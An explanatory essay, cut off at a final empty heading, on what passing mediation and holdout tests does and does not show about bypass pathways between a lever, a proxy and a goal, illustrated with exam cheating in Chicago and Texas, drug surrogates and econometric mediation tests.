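# What passing causal checks shows about untested bypass pathways

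## What are levers, proxies and bypass pathways?

When people cannot easily measure the outcome they want, the *goal*, they often base decisions on a *proxy*, a measured quantity that stands in for it. A school system uses exam scores in place of what pupils know, and a drug company uses a laboratory reading in place of how long patients live. A *lever* is an action or policy that someone uses to raise the proxy, believing that it does so by improving the goal.

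That belief can be wrong. The *intended path* runs from the lever through the goal to the proxy. A *bypass pathway* is any causal route by which the lever moves the proxy without a matching improvement in the goal. Researchers have two main ways of checking for one. In a mediation test, they check whether the lever still affects the proxy after they account for its effect on the goal. In a holdout test, they compare the proxy with a second measure of the goal that nobody is rewarded for improving. A check has *passed* if it shows no sign of a bypass. A pass is a negative result, but people often want to draw a positive conclusion from it that also covers routes and actions nobody examined.

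### A teaching programme and an exam

Suppose a state introduces a new mathematics teaching programme and judges it by the state exam. The programme is the lever, pupils' learning is the goal and the exam score is the proxy. If pupils learn more mathematics and score higher as a result, the programme works along its intended path. Scores can also rise in other ways. Teachers can drill pupils on the exam's usual question formats, or get hold of leaked questions and teach the answers. Rarely, an adult can alter the answer sheets after pupils hand them in.

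Jennings and Bearak (2014), in *"Teaching to the Test" in the NCLB Era*, found that pupils in American schools did better on questions about standards that had made up a larger share of the state test in earlier years, which suggests that teachers aimed their lessons at what they could predict. This preparation is hard to classify because pupils who practise a predictable topic do learn it. Only the part of the score gain that overstates their knowledge of the whole syllabus comes through the bypass.

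Leaked exams and altered answer sheets are plainer cases of a bypass. Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4 to 5 per cent of Chicago's elementary classrooms each year. They had the question-by-question answers of every pupil in grades 3 to 8 who took the city's standardised test between 1993 and 2000. They looked for classes where a large jump in scores was followed by an unusually small gain, or a fall, the next year, and where the answers also formed a suspicious pattern, such as a long run of identical responses from many pupils, or pupils missing easy questions and getting hard ones right. These two signs tend to occur together only in classrooms where there is cheating. Jacob and Levitt therefore had good evidence of a bypass, but they could not tell from their data whether a teacher had changed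 the sheets, given out answers during the test or taught from an exam copy obtained in advance.

### The causal graph

A causal graph is a set of variables joined by arrows. For the teaching programme it has two routes:

programme → learning → score

programme → score

The upper line is the intended path and the lower line is the bypass. An arrow from one variable to another means that the value of the one helps to determine the value of the other. Mateusz, in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, gives the usual formal version: a function fixes each variable's value from the variables that send arrows to it, plus a random component of its own. In the simplest case the functions are straight lines:

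learning = *a* × programme + chance

score = *b* × learning + *c* × programme + chance

Here "programme" is 1 for a class that receives it and 0 for a class that does not. The programme's total effect on the score is *ab* + *c*, where *ab* is the effect through learning and *c* is the effect through the bypass. If *b* = 1, a point of learning adds a point to the score. The state then sees the same 5-point rise in the average score from a programme with *a* = 5 and *c* = 0 as from one with *a* = 1 and *c* = 4. All 5 points come from learning in the first programme, but 4 of them are spurious in the second.

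Leaving an arrow out of the graph is a stronger commitment than putting one in, because a missing arrow means there is no effect at all, while an arrow allows for an effect of any size, however small. The single arrow from programme to score represents every route that avoids learning, including drilling, leaks, altered sheets and routes nobody has thought of. Mateusz uses "invisible side channels" for effects of an action that travel along routes missing from the graph its user had learned.

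*c* can also vary between classrooms. "The programme" covers whatever hundreds of teachers do in its name, so *c* could be zero in most of their classrooms and large in a few. A straight-line model with one coefficient doesn't show this variation.

### Intervening and observing

Across a school system, pupils with high scores usually know more than pupils with low ones, but raising a pupil's score does not necessarily raise what the pupil knows. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of a person who tries to make it rain by carrying an umbrella. Umbrellas and rain go together because rain leads people to carry umbrellas, not because umbrellas cause rain.

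To intervene on a variable is to set its value regardless of its usual causes. In the graph, this erases the arrows that lead into the variable. A teacher who rewrites a pupil's answer sheet erases the arrow from learning to score, so the score no longer carries information about that pupil's learning. In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, the expected learning of a pupil whom we observe to score 80 is E[learning | score = 80], while the expected learning of a pupil whose score somebody has set to 80 is E[learning | do(score = 80)]. The first quantity is informative about the pupil, but the second is just the average for pupils in general if the pupils whose scores were set were picked at random.

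Milder interventions weaken the link without cutting it. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, imagine two tests on which the same students tend to do well, partly because some students are good at taking tests. If a teacher trains everyone in test-taking, that shared cause changes and the remaining relationship depends on other factors. Scores on one test then probably become a poorer guide to scores on the other, even though nobody has cheated.

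The same distinction applies to the lever. Schools that volunteer for a new programme may have keener head teachers, who may raise scores by themselves, so comparing volunteers with other schools mixes the two effects. Random assignment removes this problem because chance decides which schools get the programme. But a randomised trial estimates the total effect *ab* + *c*. A state could run a flawless trial, find that the programme raises exam scores by 5 points, and still not know how much of that gain comes from learning. Mediation and holdout tests are meant to split the total, which requires a further measurement of learning.

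### The mirrored arrangement in medicine

In medicine the proxy more often lies between the lever and the goal. A doctor prescribes a drug to lower blood pressure because lower blood pressure should mean fewer strokes and heart attacks:

drug → blood pressure → strokes and heart attacks

drug → strokes and heart attacks

Here the bypass ends at the goal rather than the proxy. Suppose the fall in blood pressure prevents ten strokes or heart attacks per thousand patients, but the drug also damages the heart in a way that causes twelve. The reading improves as intended, and lower blood pressure does prevent strokes, yet patients have two more events per thousand overall. The damage does not change the reading, so it is a bypass in a slightly different sense from a leaked exam paper, but in both cases the proxy moves without a matching change in the goal.

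The arrangement affects what a tester must hold fixed. In the school, the tester checks whether the programme still changes scores among pupils who have learned the same amount, and in the clinic, whether the drug still changes outcomes among patients with the same blood pressure. Clinics have the advantage that strokes and deaths can eventually be counted. Learning cannot be measured directly, so researchers have to check it with another imperfect test.

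A medical proxy can also fail without a bypass of this kind. Mateusz gives the example of amyloid plaques, protein deposits in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Researchers long suspected that the plaques drive the disease and set out to develop drugs against them. If the plaques are only a symptom, there is no arrow from proxy to goal, and clearing them need not help the patient. The drug would then be more like the rewritten answer sheet than the blood-pressure pill with a side effect.

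### Goodhart's law

These failures are examples of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, he proposed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. The psychologist Donald Campbell similarly proposed that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more they will corrupt it. Scott Garrabrant later distinguished four mechanisms behind these failures, which he and Manheim then described in more detail.

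In the *regressional* variant, selecting for a high proxy also selects for the error in it, so the schools with the best scores got them partly by luck. In the *extremal* variant, selection pushes the proxy into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds, as when the very highest scores come mostly from classrooms where the exam paper had leaked. In the *causal* variant, an intervention changes or cuts the connection between proxy and goal. In the *adversarial* variant, an agent with different aims exploits others' reliance on the proxy.

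The boundaries between these categories are loose. If the authority that set the exam rewrites the answers, Manheim and Garrabrant count the case as causal. If a teacher does it in response to the authority's incentives, they count it as adversarial, though they note that the teacher is still using a causal route. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be a very useful category and that the regressional variant does not feel like what the original law was about. Both complaints seem fair, but they matter little here because a bypass pathway is a causal route whatever the motive of the person who uses it.

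The causal variant is the one that leads people to test their levers. Regressional error arises from selection alone, even if nobody acts on the system, and the remedy is to discount high scores by a suitable amount. A causal failure depends on whether a particular arrow exists, and an experiment can provide evidence about that. The state can run the programme in some schools and not in others, measure learning separately, and estimate *c*. The other two variants are much harder to test for. Extremal failure may leave no trace while people are optimising only weakly, and adversaries have reason to wait until the test is over, as Demski and Garrabrant point out. They add that the variants tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimisation, regressional first, then causal, extremal and adversarial, and they warn against thinking that a solution to some of them solves the whole problem.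 So a programme can genuinely pass a causal check and remain open to extremal and adversarial failure.

### Three claims that a pass might support

Suppose that the state has run its check on the teaching programme and the check has passed. Officials might then say any of the following:

1. The check detected no bypass.
2. Any bypass of the kind tested is small.
3. No important bypass exists among the actions that people will take, including actions nobody has tried.

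Only the last of these is certification. The statements sound alike and the evidence they need is very different.

A passed check records only that nothing was detected. Its value as evidence depends on the *miss probability*, the chance that the check passes even though a given bypass is present. Jacob and Levitt simulated cheating by altering pupils' answers, ran their method on the altered classrooms, and found that it missed many cases of moderate cheating. They also said that the method was unlikely to detect subtler help, such as extra time. A flag from their method was good evidence of cheating, since in a retest under controlled conditions the suspected classrooms' scores fell sharply while the unsuspected ones kept their gains. But an unflagged classroom could still have had a teacher who cheated moderately.

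An evaluator needs an upper bound to claim that a bypass of the tested kind is small. If the estimate of *c* for the teaching programme is 0 points with a standard error of 1 point, the usual 95 per cent interval runs from about −2 to +2, so a bypass worth 2 of the 5 points is still compatible with the data. A larger study would narrow the interval, so a good check can support the claim that a bypass of this kind is small.

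It is still a claim about whatever the check averaged over. In the suspect Chicago classroom that Jacob and Levitt use as an example, pupils gained 1.7 grade equivalents in a year, where one grade equivalent is roughly what a typical classroom gains. If 5 per cent of classrooms had that excess of 0.7, the citywide average would rise by 0.035, about a third of a month's schooling. An evaluator looking at the whole city would probably report that any bypass was small, and would be right about the average, even though about two fifths of the year's gain in the affected classrooms would be false.

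A second difficulty with averages is that a gap between two measures doesn't show what caused it. In *Two Watches*, reardon, Ho and Min (2026) estimated that from 2009 to 2024, scores on state tests rose faster than scores on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal sample test with low stakes for schools, by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years. Teaching to the test or cheating could produce such a gap. So could a difference in what the two tests cover, in which case some of the extra gain on the state test is real learning that the federal test doesn't measure. The size of the bypass therefore can't be determined from the size or sign of the gap.

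Certification requires more than a tighter bound because it concerns actions that people will take in the future, and a check has a limited *coverage*, the range of actions, conditions and pathways that it could have registered. Conditions can quickly move outside that range, as they did in Chicago. After a change of leadership in 1996, the school system attached much more weight to test results, particularly for low-achieving pupils. Jacob and Levitt found that cheating then rose sharply in low-achieving classrooms but did not increase in the others. Even a flawless evaluation of those low-achieving classrooms in 1995 would have been a badly misleading forecast for 1997.

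## What does a passed mediation test show?

A mediation test of the teaching programme compares pupils who have learned the same amount. This is difficult because nobody can assign a pupil an amount of learning, and pupils who have learned the same amount may differ in other ways. Economists have recently proposed two tests that handle this problem differently, and passing one does not mean the same as passing the other.

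### Direct and indirect effects

Let Y(*d*, *m*) be the score that a pupil would get if we set the programme to *d* and the pupil's learning to *m*, where *d* is 1 with the programme and 0 without it. In causal inference, the lever is called the *treatment*, the goal the *mediator* and the proxy the *outcome*. If learning has only two levels, 1 for pupils who have mastered the syllabus and 0 for the rest, each pupil has four of these *potential outcomes*, Y(0, 0), Y(0, 1), Y(1, 0) and Y(1, 1), and we see only one of them.

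The *controlled direct effect* at *m* is

E[Y(1, *m*) − Y(0, *m*)]

The controlled direct effect at *m* is the average change in score from switching the programme on while holding learning at *m*. It is zero at every *m* if the mediator fully captures the treatment's effect (Chetty and Imai 2025, *Uncovering Causal Mechanisms*). In the straight-line model of the programme it is always *c*, but in general it can depend on *m*. Suppose leaked answers add 10 points for pupils who have not mastered the syllabus and nothing for pupils who have, because they would have answered correctly anyway. The controlled direct effect is then 10 at *m* = 0 and zero at *m* = 1, so a tester who looked only at pupils who had mastered the syllabus would find no bypass.

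Splitting the total effect into two parts requires a slightly different definition. Let M(*d*) be the learning a pupil would reach with the programme set to *d*. The *natural direct effect*, E[Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))], is the effect of giving pupils the programme while keeping their learning where it would have been without it. The *natural indirect effect*, E[Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))], is the effect of then moving their learning to the level the programme produces. The two add up to the total effect, but they can have opposite signs, so a direct effect can be larger than the total.

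*Full mediation* means that the lever affects the proxy only through the goal. Kwon and Roth (2026), in *Testing Mechanisms*, test a strict version, the *sharp null of full mediation*, under which Y(0, *m*) = Y(1, *m*) for every pupil and every *m*, so the score depends on learning alone. The sharp null can be false even when the average direct effect is zero, for example if a leak adds 5 points to the scores of half the pupils and a confusing new notation takes 5 points off the scores of the other half.

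### Why adding the goal to a regression is not enough

Researchers often regress the score on the programme, add learning to the regression, and see whether the programme's coefficient falls to about zero. Huber, Kloiber and Lafférs (2026), in *Testing Full Mediation of Treatment Effects and the Identifiability of Causal Mechanisms*, explain that this is generally invalid when unmeasured causes affect both the mediator and the outcome, even if chance decided who got the treatment. Support at home is a likely cause of this kind, since it can help a pupil to learn and also help the same pupil to cope with an exam. Suppose that

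learning = 5 × programme + home support + chance

score = learning + home support + *c* × programme + chance

where home support and the chance part of learning follow the same distribution, and *c* is zero, so there is no bypass.

A pupil in the programme gains 5 points of learning from it. A pupil outside the programme who has learned the same amount must have made up those 5 points from home support and luck, on average 2.5 from each. Home support also raises the score directly, so the pupil outside the programme scores 2.5 points more. The regression therefore gives the programme a coefficient of −2.5 although it has no direct effect. Statisticians call this *collider bias*. The programme and home support both affect learning, so comparing pupils with equal learning creates an association between them that random assignment had removed.

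The same bias can hide a bypass. If *c* is 2.5, the bias and the bypass cancel, so the coefficient is zero. The programme then raises scores by 7.5 points, a third of which are spurious, and adding more pupils would not reveal the bypass.

In an example from Chetty and Imai's lecture, two methods give very different estimates of a direct effect. Chen, Chen and Liu (2019), in *The Impact of Family Composition on Educational Achievement*, studied first-born girls in Taiwan whose next sibling was either a boy or a girl. A brother may take family resources away from his older sister, but his birth also tends to mean fewer children in the family, which leaves more for her. A standard mediation analysis estimates the direct effect of having a brother on the girl's university admission at −0.01 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.14, which looks like a pass. An analysis that uses twin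 births as a source of chance variation in family size estimates a direct effect of −2.0 points and an effect through family size of +2.2 points, each with a standard error of about 1.1. The total is about 0.2 points in both analyses. The twin estimates are imprecise, and they are right only if twins affect the older girl's admission through family size alone. Still, the direct effect could be about ten times the size of the total even though the standard analysis puts it near zero.

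### An inequality test that allows unmeasured causes

Kwon and Roth's test assumes that the treatment is assigned at random and that it never pushes anyone's mediator in the wrong direction (*monotonicity*). The tester does not need to know every cause that learning and scores share. Here, monotonicity means the programme never makes a pupil learn less. With two levels of learning, that leaves three types of pupil: *always-takers*, who master the syllabus with or without the programme, *never-takers*, who don't master it either way, and *compliers*, who master it only with the programme. Under the sharp null, the programme cannot change a never-taker's score because it does not change that pupil's learning.

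Suppose there are 100 pupils in each arm of a trial. Without the programme, 60 pupils fail to master the syllabus, and 10 of those 60 score above 70 anyway. With the programme, only 45 fail to master it. The programme has moved 15 pupils out of the unmastered group and, by monotonicity, nobody into it. If it works only through learning, the pupils who remain in the group score exactly what they would have scored without it, so at most 10 of them can be above 70. If the tester counts 16, at least 6 of the 45 never-takers, or 13 per cent, must have gained their high scores by another route. In general, for any range of scores *A*,

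P(score in *A*, not mastered | programme) ≤ P(score in *A*, not mastered | no programme)

A mirror-image inequality applies to pupils who have mastered the syllabus, whose numbers in any range of scores can only grow. (These calculations ignore sampling error, which a real test has to allow for.)

Econometricians already used these inequalities to test *instrumental variables*, variables that shift a cause and affect the outcome in no other way. Under the sharp null and the two assumptions, the treatment is an instrument for the mediator, so the same tests apply. Kwon and Roth extend them to mediators with several levels and to several mediators at once. In these cases, the data no longer determine the share of each type of pupil, so the tester has to check whether some mix of types satisfies all the inequalities at once.

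Kwon and Roth also prove that the inequalities are "sharp", meaning that they use all the information in the data (the word has a different meaning in "sharp null"). If the inequalities hold, at least one fully mediated model satisfies the assumptions and would have produced exactly these data. Even with unlimited data, a pass would show only that such a model exists.

Suppose the tester counts 10 unmastered pupils above 70 in the programme arm, so the inequality holds. There may have been no bypass, with all 15 compliers coming from the 50 unmastered pupils with low scores. Or 6 of the compliers may have come from the 10 high scorers, leaving only 4, and leaked answers may then have lifted 6 other unmastered pupils above 70. Both cases leave 45 unmastered pupils, 10 with high scores and 35 with low ones, so the tester cannot tell from these data which occurred without a further assumption.

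The test also cannot detect a bypass that affects only compliers. Kwon and Roth show that a model with no direct effect on compliers can always fit the data equally well. If the programme teaches a pupil the syllabus and somebody also gives her the exam paper, her score isn't evidence of a bypass, because her learning changed too. The test is therefore less informative the more the lever improves the goal, which is a problem for a tester who wants to approve effective programmes. If the effect on learning is so large that every pupil could be a complier, the sharp null has no testable consequences.

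### Full mediation in two experiments

In both of Kwon and Roth's applications, the "bypass" is another mechanism that might be desirable, but the logic is the same as for the exam.

Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, found that most men in their Saudi Arabian sample underestimated how many other men supported women working outside the home. They told a randomly chosen group the true figures. At the end of the session, every man could either sign his wife up for a job-search service or take a gift card. The information increased sign-ups, and three to five months later the informed men's wives were more likely to have applied for jobs. Kwon and Roth examined whether sign-up could account for the whole increase in applications.

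If the information affected job applications only through use of the service, the treated group should have contained no more women who applied for jobs without using it than the control group. It contained more, and Kwon and Roth reject full mediation (p = 0.02). They estimate that the information affected at least 11 per cent of never-takers, the couples who would not have used the service with or without the information. The average effect on never-takers was between 0.11 and 0.18, compared with 0.12 in the whole sample, so the other route was not minor. The main analysis leaves out men who had not underestimated others' support, because the information might have discouraged them from signing up. The estimated lower bound stays above zero unless more than 7 per cent of the sample were discouraged in this way.

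The other experiment began as a trial of cognitive behavioural therapy for depressed mothers in rural Pakistan. In *Maternal Depression, Women's Empowerment, and Parental Investment*, Baranov, Bhalotra, Biroli and Maselko (2020) followed up with the women after seven years. They found that those in the therapy group had more control over money and were more likely to work outside the home. They suggested that support within the household might explain this, since therapy also improved women's relationships with their husbands and made it more likely that a grandmother lived in the home.

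Kwon and Roth find that neither a grandmother's presence (p = 0.02) nor the relationship with the husband (p = 0.03) accounts for the whole effect of therapy by itself. Therapy affected at least 19 per cent of the women who would have had no grandmother at home with or without it. When Kwon and Roth test both mediators together, they can no longer reject full mediation (p = 0.65). They warn that this result does not rule out other mechanisms, and means only that the data are statistically consistent with these two being enough.

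In Kwon and Roth's joint test, therapy was still estimated to affect at least 7 per cent of the women whose mediators it left unchanged, but that estimate was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The joint hypothesis is also easier to satisfy than either of the separate ones, because it allows therapy to work through a grandmother's presence, the relationship, or both. Each added mediator makes the test easier to pass and leaves fewer women who are known to have the same mediator values in both arms, so a tester who keeps adding mediators until the test passes learns little.

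### A stricter test of a joint hypothesis

Huber and colleagues return to the comparison that the ordinary regression makes, but draw a different conclusion from it. Their condition is that the outcome is statistically independent of the treatment among people with the same mediator value and the same covariates, which are characteristics that the researcher measured before treatment. For the programme, this means that among similar pupils who have learned the same amount, knowing who was in the programme does not help to predict scores. (In medicine, Prentice proposed a closely related condition for surrogate measures in 1989.)

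Their Theorem 1 states what follows from this condition. Assume that chance decides treatment among people with the same covariates, that treatment changes the mediator for at least some people, and that the causal arrows run forward in time. Then the independence condition holds if and only if two other things are both true:

- the treatment affects the outcome only through the mediator;
- no unmeasured cause affects both the mediator and the outcome.

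If the condition fails, the cause could be a bypass or something like home support, and the test cannot show which. If it holds, both problems are absent. In principle, passing this test therefore establishes much more than passing Kwon and Roth's, which is possible even when a bypass exists. The theorem needs a further assumption to support this conclusion, and the test has other limits.

The further assumption is *faithfulness*, meaning that two variables are independent only if no open path connects them in the causal graph. This rules out exact cancellation, so the theorem does not cover the regression example with *c* = 2.5. In that example, a bypass and collider bias cancelled, and average scores at each level of learning were the same with and without the programme.

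*Common support* requires every combination of mediator value and covariates to include both treated and untreated people. If some pupils in the programme reach a level of learning that nobody outside it reaches, there is nobody to compare them with. Huber and colleagues note that the test can still be run on the remaining pupils, but it then covers only them. In their simulations, they drop anyone whose probability of treatment, given the mediator and covariates, is below 5 per cent or above 95 per cent. The excluded pupils would often be those with the largest gains, whom a suspicious tester would most want to examine.

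The test also cannot detect a violation that affects only counterfactual outcomes, such as the score a pupil who mastered the syllabus would have got if she had not. Huber and colleagues think such violations are unlikely because they require very particular conditions, and in most social experiments they are probably right. But the most ambitious teachers might be the ones who would leak the exam if their classes fell behind, and their classes might never fall behind because those teachers also teach well. In that case no leak occurs and the test passes correctly for that year, but the teachers would still leak the exam if a harder syllabus made their classes fall behind.

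In practice Huber and colleagues compare averages rather than whole distributions, so the test misses a bypass that raises some pupils' scores by 5 points and lowers those of similar pupils by 5. They also show that if the treatment was not random, the test does not detect a cause that affects both treatment and mediator. In simulations with such a cause, the test failed about 5 per cent of the time, the same as when nothing was wrong. If keen head teachers adopt the programme and their pupils would have learned more anyway, the programme could therefore look better than it is and still pass. Two ways of estimating its effect might even agree, because both have the same bias.

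Huber and colleagues applied their test to the same two experiments and reject their joint hypothesis every time. The table gives the p-values.

| Experiment and mediator | Kwon and Roth: full mediation | Huber and colleagues: full mediation and no shared unmeasured cause |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia: sign-up for job service | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| Pakistan: grandmother in the home | 0.02 | 0.011 |
| Pakistan: relationship with husband | 0.03 | 0.022 |
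| Pakistan: both mediators | 0.65 | 0.013 |

In the last row, household support passes one test and fails the other. Huber and colleagues offer two explanations. The two mediators may carry the whole effect while something unmeasured, such as resilience or social skill, improves both a woman's relationships and her control over money. Alternatively, another pathway may exist that Kwon and Roth's inequalities were too loose to reveal. The data are compatible with either explanation, so it would be wrong to cite the 0.65 as evidence against other mechanisms or the 0.013 as proof of one.

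### Reading a pass through its confidence interval

An imprecise mediation test can pass despite a large direct effect, even if all its assumptions hold. Suppose the programme's total effect is a gain of 5 points, and a valid test estimates its direct effect at 0.5 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −2.5 to 3.5. The test passes because the interval contains zero (p ≈ 0.74). But the interval also extends to 3.5, so the data are compatible with a bypass that carries 70 per cent of the gain.

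To claim that a bypass carries no more than 20 per cent of the gain, the state would need an interval with an upper limit of 1 point. If the estimate stayed at 0.5, the interval would have to shrink from 3 points either side to 0.5. Its width is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so this would take about 36 times as many pupils.

Simulations also show how often these tests miss a bypass. Huber and colleagues simulated a treatment whose direct effect made up 20 per cent of the total. Their test detected this bypass 20.8 per cent of the time with 1,000 observations and 83.5 per cent of the time with 4,000. Kwon and Roth ran simulations modelled on the Saudi experiment, which had 284 participants. Their recommended test detected a direct effect as large as the one in the real data 63 per cent of the time, and one roughly half that size 19 per cent of the time. A pass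 in a study of that size would have been poor evidence that sign-up explained the whole effect.

### Pathways that cancel or lie idle

Testing more pupils will not reveal two bypass pathways that offset each other. Suppose that drilling on question formats adds 3 points that do not reflect any learning. The programme also replaces a weekly lesson of timed practice papers, and losing this practice lowers scores by 3 points without reducing pupils' mathematical knowledge. The net direct effect is 3 − 3 = 0. A perfect mediation test passes correctly, because the programme's direct effect is zero at this dose.

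The state then doubles the programme. Drilling now adds 6 points, but the practice lesson is already gone, so the loss stays at 3. This leaves a bypass of 6 − 3 = 3 points, although nobody has added a new way of raising scores. A tester who had run the programme at two doses could have found the bypass before the expansion.

The faithfulness assumption rules out exact cancellation because it would be a coincidence. This is reasonable for the theorem but less reassuring in practice, because a real test will usually pass even if the pathways cancel only approximately. With the interval in the earlier example, any estimate between about −3 and +3 would have passed. Cancellation is also less of a coincidence when people adjust a programme until it passes the test, since one way to pass is to add something that offsets the bypass.

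A pathway can also be idle during the test. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with the right name. Three components are mainly responsible for choosing the name, but removing all three changes the model's preference for it by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight backup components compensate. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can give exactly the same measurements in the intact model as a component that does nothing, so a tester can distinguish them only by removing the main pathway. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that such backups switch on. They weakened the main signal by degrees and found that seven of the ten components they could reach in this circuit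 responded in proportion. This suggests that these components were already active, opposing the signal, and stopped opposing it when it was removed. On either account, testing the parts one at a time in the intact model poorly predicts how the model will behave without the main pathway.

### When the goal itself is badly measured

The example so far assumes that the tester knows how much each pupil learned. In reality, the state can only measure this with another test, and the effect of that test's errors depends on their source.

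Random errors in measuring the mediator tend to make a mediation test detect a bypass that doesn't exist. Suppose there is no bypass and the programme adds 5 points of learning, but the errors in the learning test are as large as the ordinary differences in learning between pupils. If two pupils get the same result on that test, the one in the programme has on average learned 2.5 points more than the one outside it, and so scores 2.5 points more in the exam. The tester would wrongly report a bypass carrying half the gain. Grouping pupils into broad levels can have a similar effect, because a pupil who learns a good deal but stays below the mastery line counts as unchanged.

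Kwon and Roth describe a correction for random error. If a learning test misclassifies 10 per cent of pupils who have mastered the syllabus and 10 per cent of those who have not, a school where 30 per cent have mastered it will appear to have 34 per cent (0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 70). A researcher who knows the error rates can work backwards from 34 to 30, and do the same for each combination of exam score and programme status before running the mediation test. The correction requires that, among pupils with the same true learning, the errors are unrelated to the programme or the exam score.

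That requirement fails if the programme affects the learning test in the same way as the exam. For example, a programme might add 1 point of real learning and 4 points from drilling. If the learning test uses the same question formats as the exam, drilling raises both results by 4 points, so both show a gain of 5. Pupils with equal results on the learning test then get equal exam scores whether or not they were in the programme. The estimated direct effect is zero and the mediation test passes, although 4 of those 5 points came from drilling.

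## What does a passed holdout test show?

A mediation test can miss drilling when the learning test uses the same question formats as the exam, and a holdout test has the same weakness. In a holdout test, the state gives pupils a second exam that teachers have not seen and that carries no rewards, then compares the gains on the two exams. Scores should rise only on the state exam if teachers obtained its questions and taught the answers, but on both if pupils learned more mathematics. The test passes when the two gains are about equal.

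### What the gap between two exams contains

Both gains can be split into parts:

proxy = goal + *s* + *u*

holdout = goal + *s* + *v*

Each term is a change in the average since the programme began, measured in points. "Goal" is the gain in learning, *s* is distortion common to both exams, *u* is distortion in the state exam alone and *v* is distortion in the holdout alone. A route can contribute to more than one term. If drilling adds 5 points to the state exam and 3 to the holdout, 3 of those points belong to *s* and the other 2 to *u*. Subtracting the second line from the first gives

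proxy − holdout = *u* − *v*

The goal and the common distortion *s* both cancel out of the gap, so the gap is the same whether *s* is zero or 50 points.

Suppose the state exam score rises by 10 points and the holdout score by 9. If nothing distorts the holdout alone, the 1-point gap is spurious gain. The other 9 points could all be learning, or they could be 4 points of learning and 5 of distortion common to both tests. In the second case, 6 of the 10 points are spurious, although the gap is only 1 point. Learning could even have fallen by 3 points while common distortion added 12 to both scores.

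The one-point gap is ambiguous too. It could come from a small leak (*u* = 1, *v* = 0), from a larger leak partly masked by lenient marking of the holdout (*u* = 4, *v* = 3), or from pupils making less effort on an exam that didn't count (*u* = 0, *v* = −1). Testing more pupils would make the estimate of the gap more precise, but it would not separate these cases or provide any information about *s*. A third exam of the same kind would not provide information about *s* either, because it would have the same *s*.

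Which term a route falls into depends on how the holdout differs from the exam:

| Route to a higher exam score | Holdout with new questions in the same format | Holdout in a different format |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers teach leaked answers | *u* | *u* |
| Teachers drill question formats | *s* | mostly *u* |
| Schools keep weak pupils out of the tested year | *s* | *s* |

A holdout in a different format therefore exposes more, but it is also more likely to cover different mathematics, which can produce a gap even without a bypass. The more closely the holdout resembles the exam, the fewer false alarms it gives and the larger *s* is. Any holdout stops being one if officials repeatedly use it to choose between programmes, because they are then selecting for distortions in the holdout as well.

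Testers also have to compare gains, because a high correlation between two exams is weak evidence against a bypass. If drilling adds 5 points to every pupil's state exam score, the pupils keep the same order and the correlation with the holdout doesn't change. Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton (2001), in *Toward a framework for validating gains under high-stakes conditions*, argue that traditional ways of validating a test are inadequate, partly because they were not designed to separate meaningful gains from inflated ones.

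### Gains on two tests in Texas

In the 1990s, scores on the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS) rose so quickly that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". Pupils had to pass the test to graduate from high school, and the results affected teachers' and principals' evaluations and sometimes their pay. Teachers gave the test to their own pupils. The state published the questions after each round and wrote new ones for the next, but the new questions looked much like the old ones.

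In *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) used the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a low-stakes federal test, as a holdout. People other than the classroom teacher administer NAEP, and each pupil gets only some of its questions, which are a mix of multiple choice, short answer and essay. Klein and colleagues compared fourth graders in one year with fourth graders four years later, made the same comparison for eighth graders in mathematics, and expressed each gain as a fraction of the standard deviation of pupils' scores.

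Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on NAEP rose by 0.13 standard deviations for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour. On TAAS, the state test, the gains ranged from 0.31 to 0.49, with the smallest among white pupils. White pupils therefore gained about 0.18 more on TAAS than on NAEP, a difference of more than half their TAAS gain. The gap between the average scores of white and black pupils grew slightly on NAEP but shrank on TAAS, where by 1998 it was about half as large as on NAEP.

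This holdout test clearly failed, but Klein and colleagues say they do not know what caused the discrepancy. They think it plausible that many schools spent a great deal of class time on narrow preparation for TAAS, which is consistent with teacher surveys. Part of the gap could be real learning, because TAAS followed the Texas curriculum and NAEP did not, and Klein and colleagues did not compare the content of the two tests in detail. Weak effort on NAEP is a less likely explanation, because it would lower scores by a similar amount every year and so have little effect on the gains.

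Klein and colleagues also tested about 2,000 fifth graders in 20 Texas schools. A few weeks after taking TAAS, the pupils sat three other tests, including a mathematics test with open-ended questions. Scores on that test and TAAS mathematics had a correlation of 0.46 among pupils, which was somewhat lower than usual but unremarkable, and 0.02 among school averages. The three other tests correlated with one another at about 0.55 among pupils and between 0.71 and 0.88 among schools, so averaging by school should have strengthened the relationship. One possible explanation is that schools inflated their TAAS scores by different amounts, which would change the ranking of schools but largely preserve the ranking of pupils within each school. Klein and colleagues were reluctant to draw conclusions from only 20 schools, none of them chosen to represent the state.

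Other researchers read the Texas record more favourably. David Grissmer, who like Klein's team worked at the research organisation RAND, found that Texas and North Carolina had made the largest average gains in the country on seven NAEP tests between 1990 and 1996 (Education Week, 2000). The two teams' RAND studies of 2000 disagree mainly over how much Texas pupils learned compared with pupils elsewhere, although Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* describes the studies as in direct conflict. Klein and colleagues agree that Texas beat the national trend in fourth-grade mathematics, where NAEP scores rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations between 1992 and 1996. Even there, gains on TAAS over a later, overlapping period were much larger, so the state's exam results could have been inflated even if its programme was excellent.

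### Distortions that reach both tests

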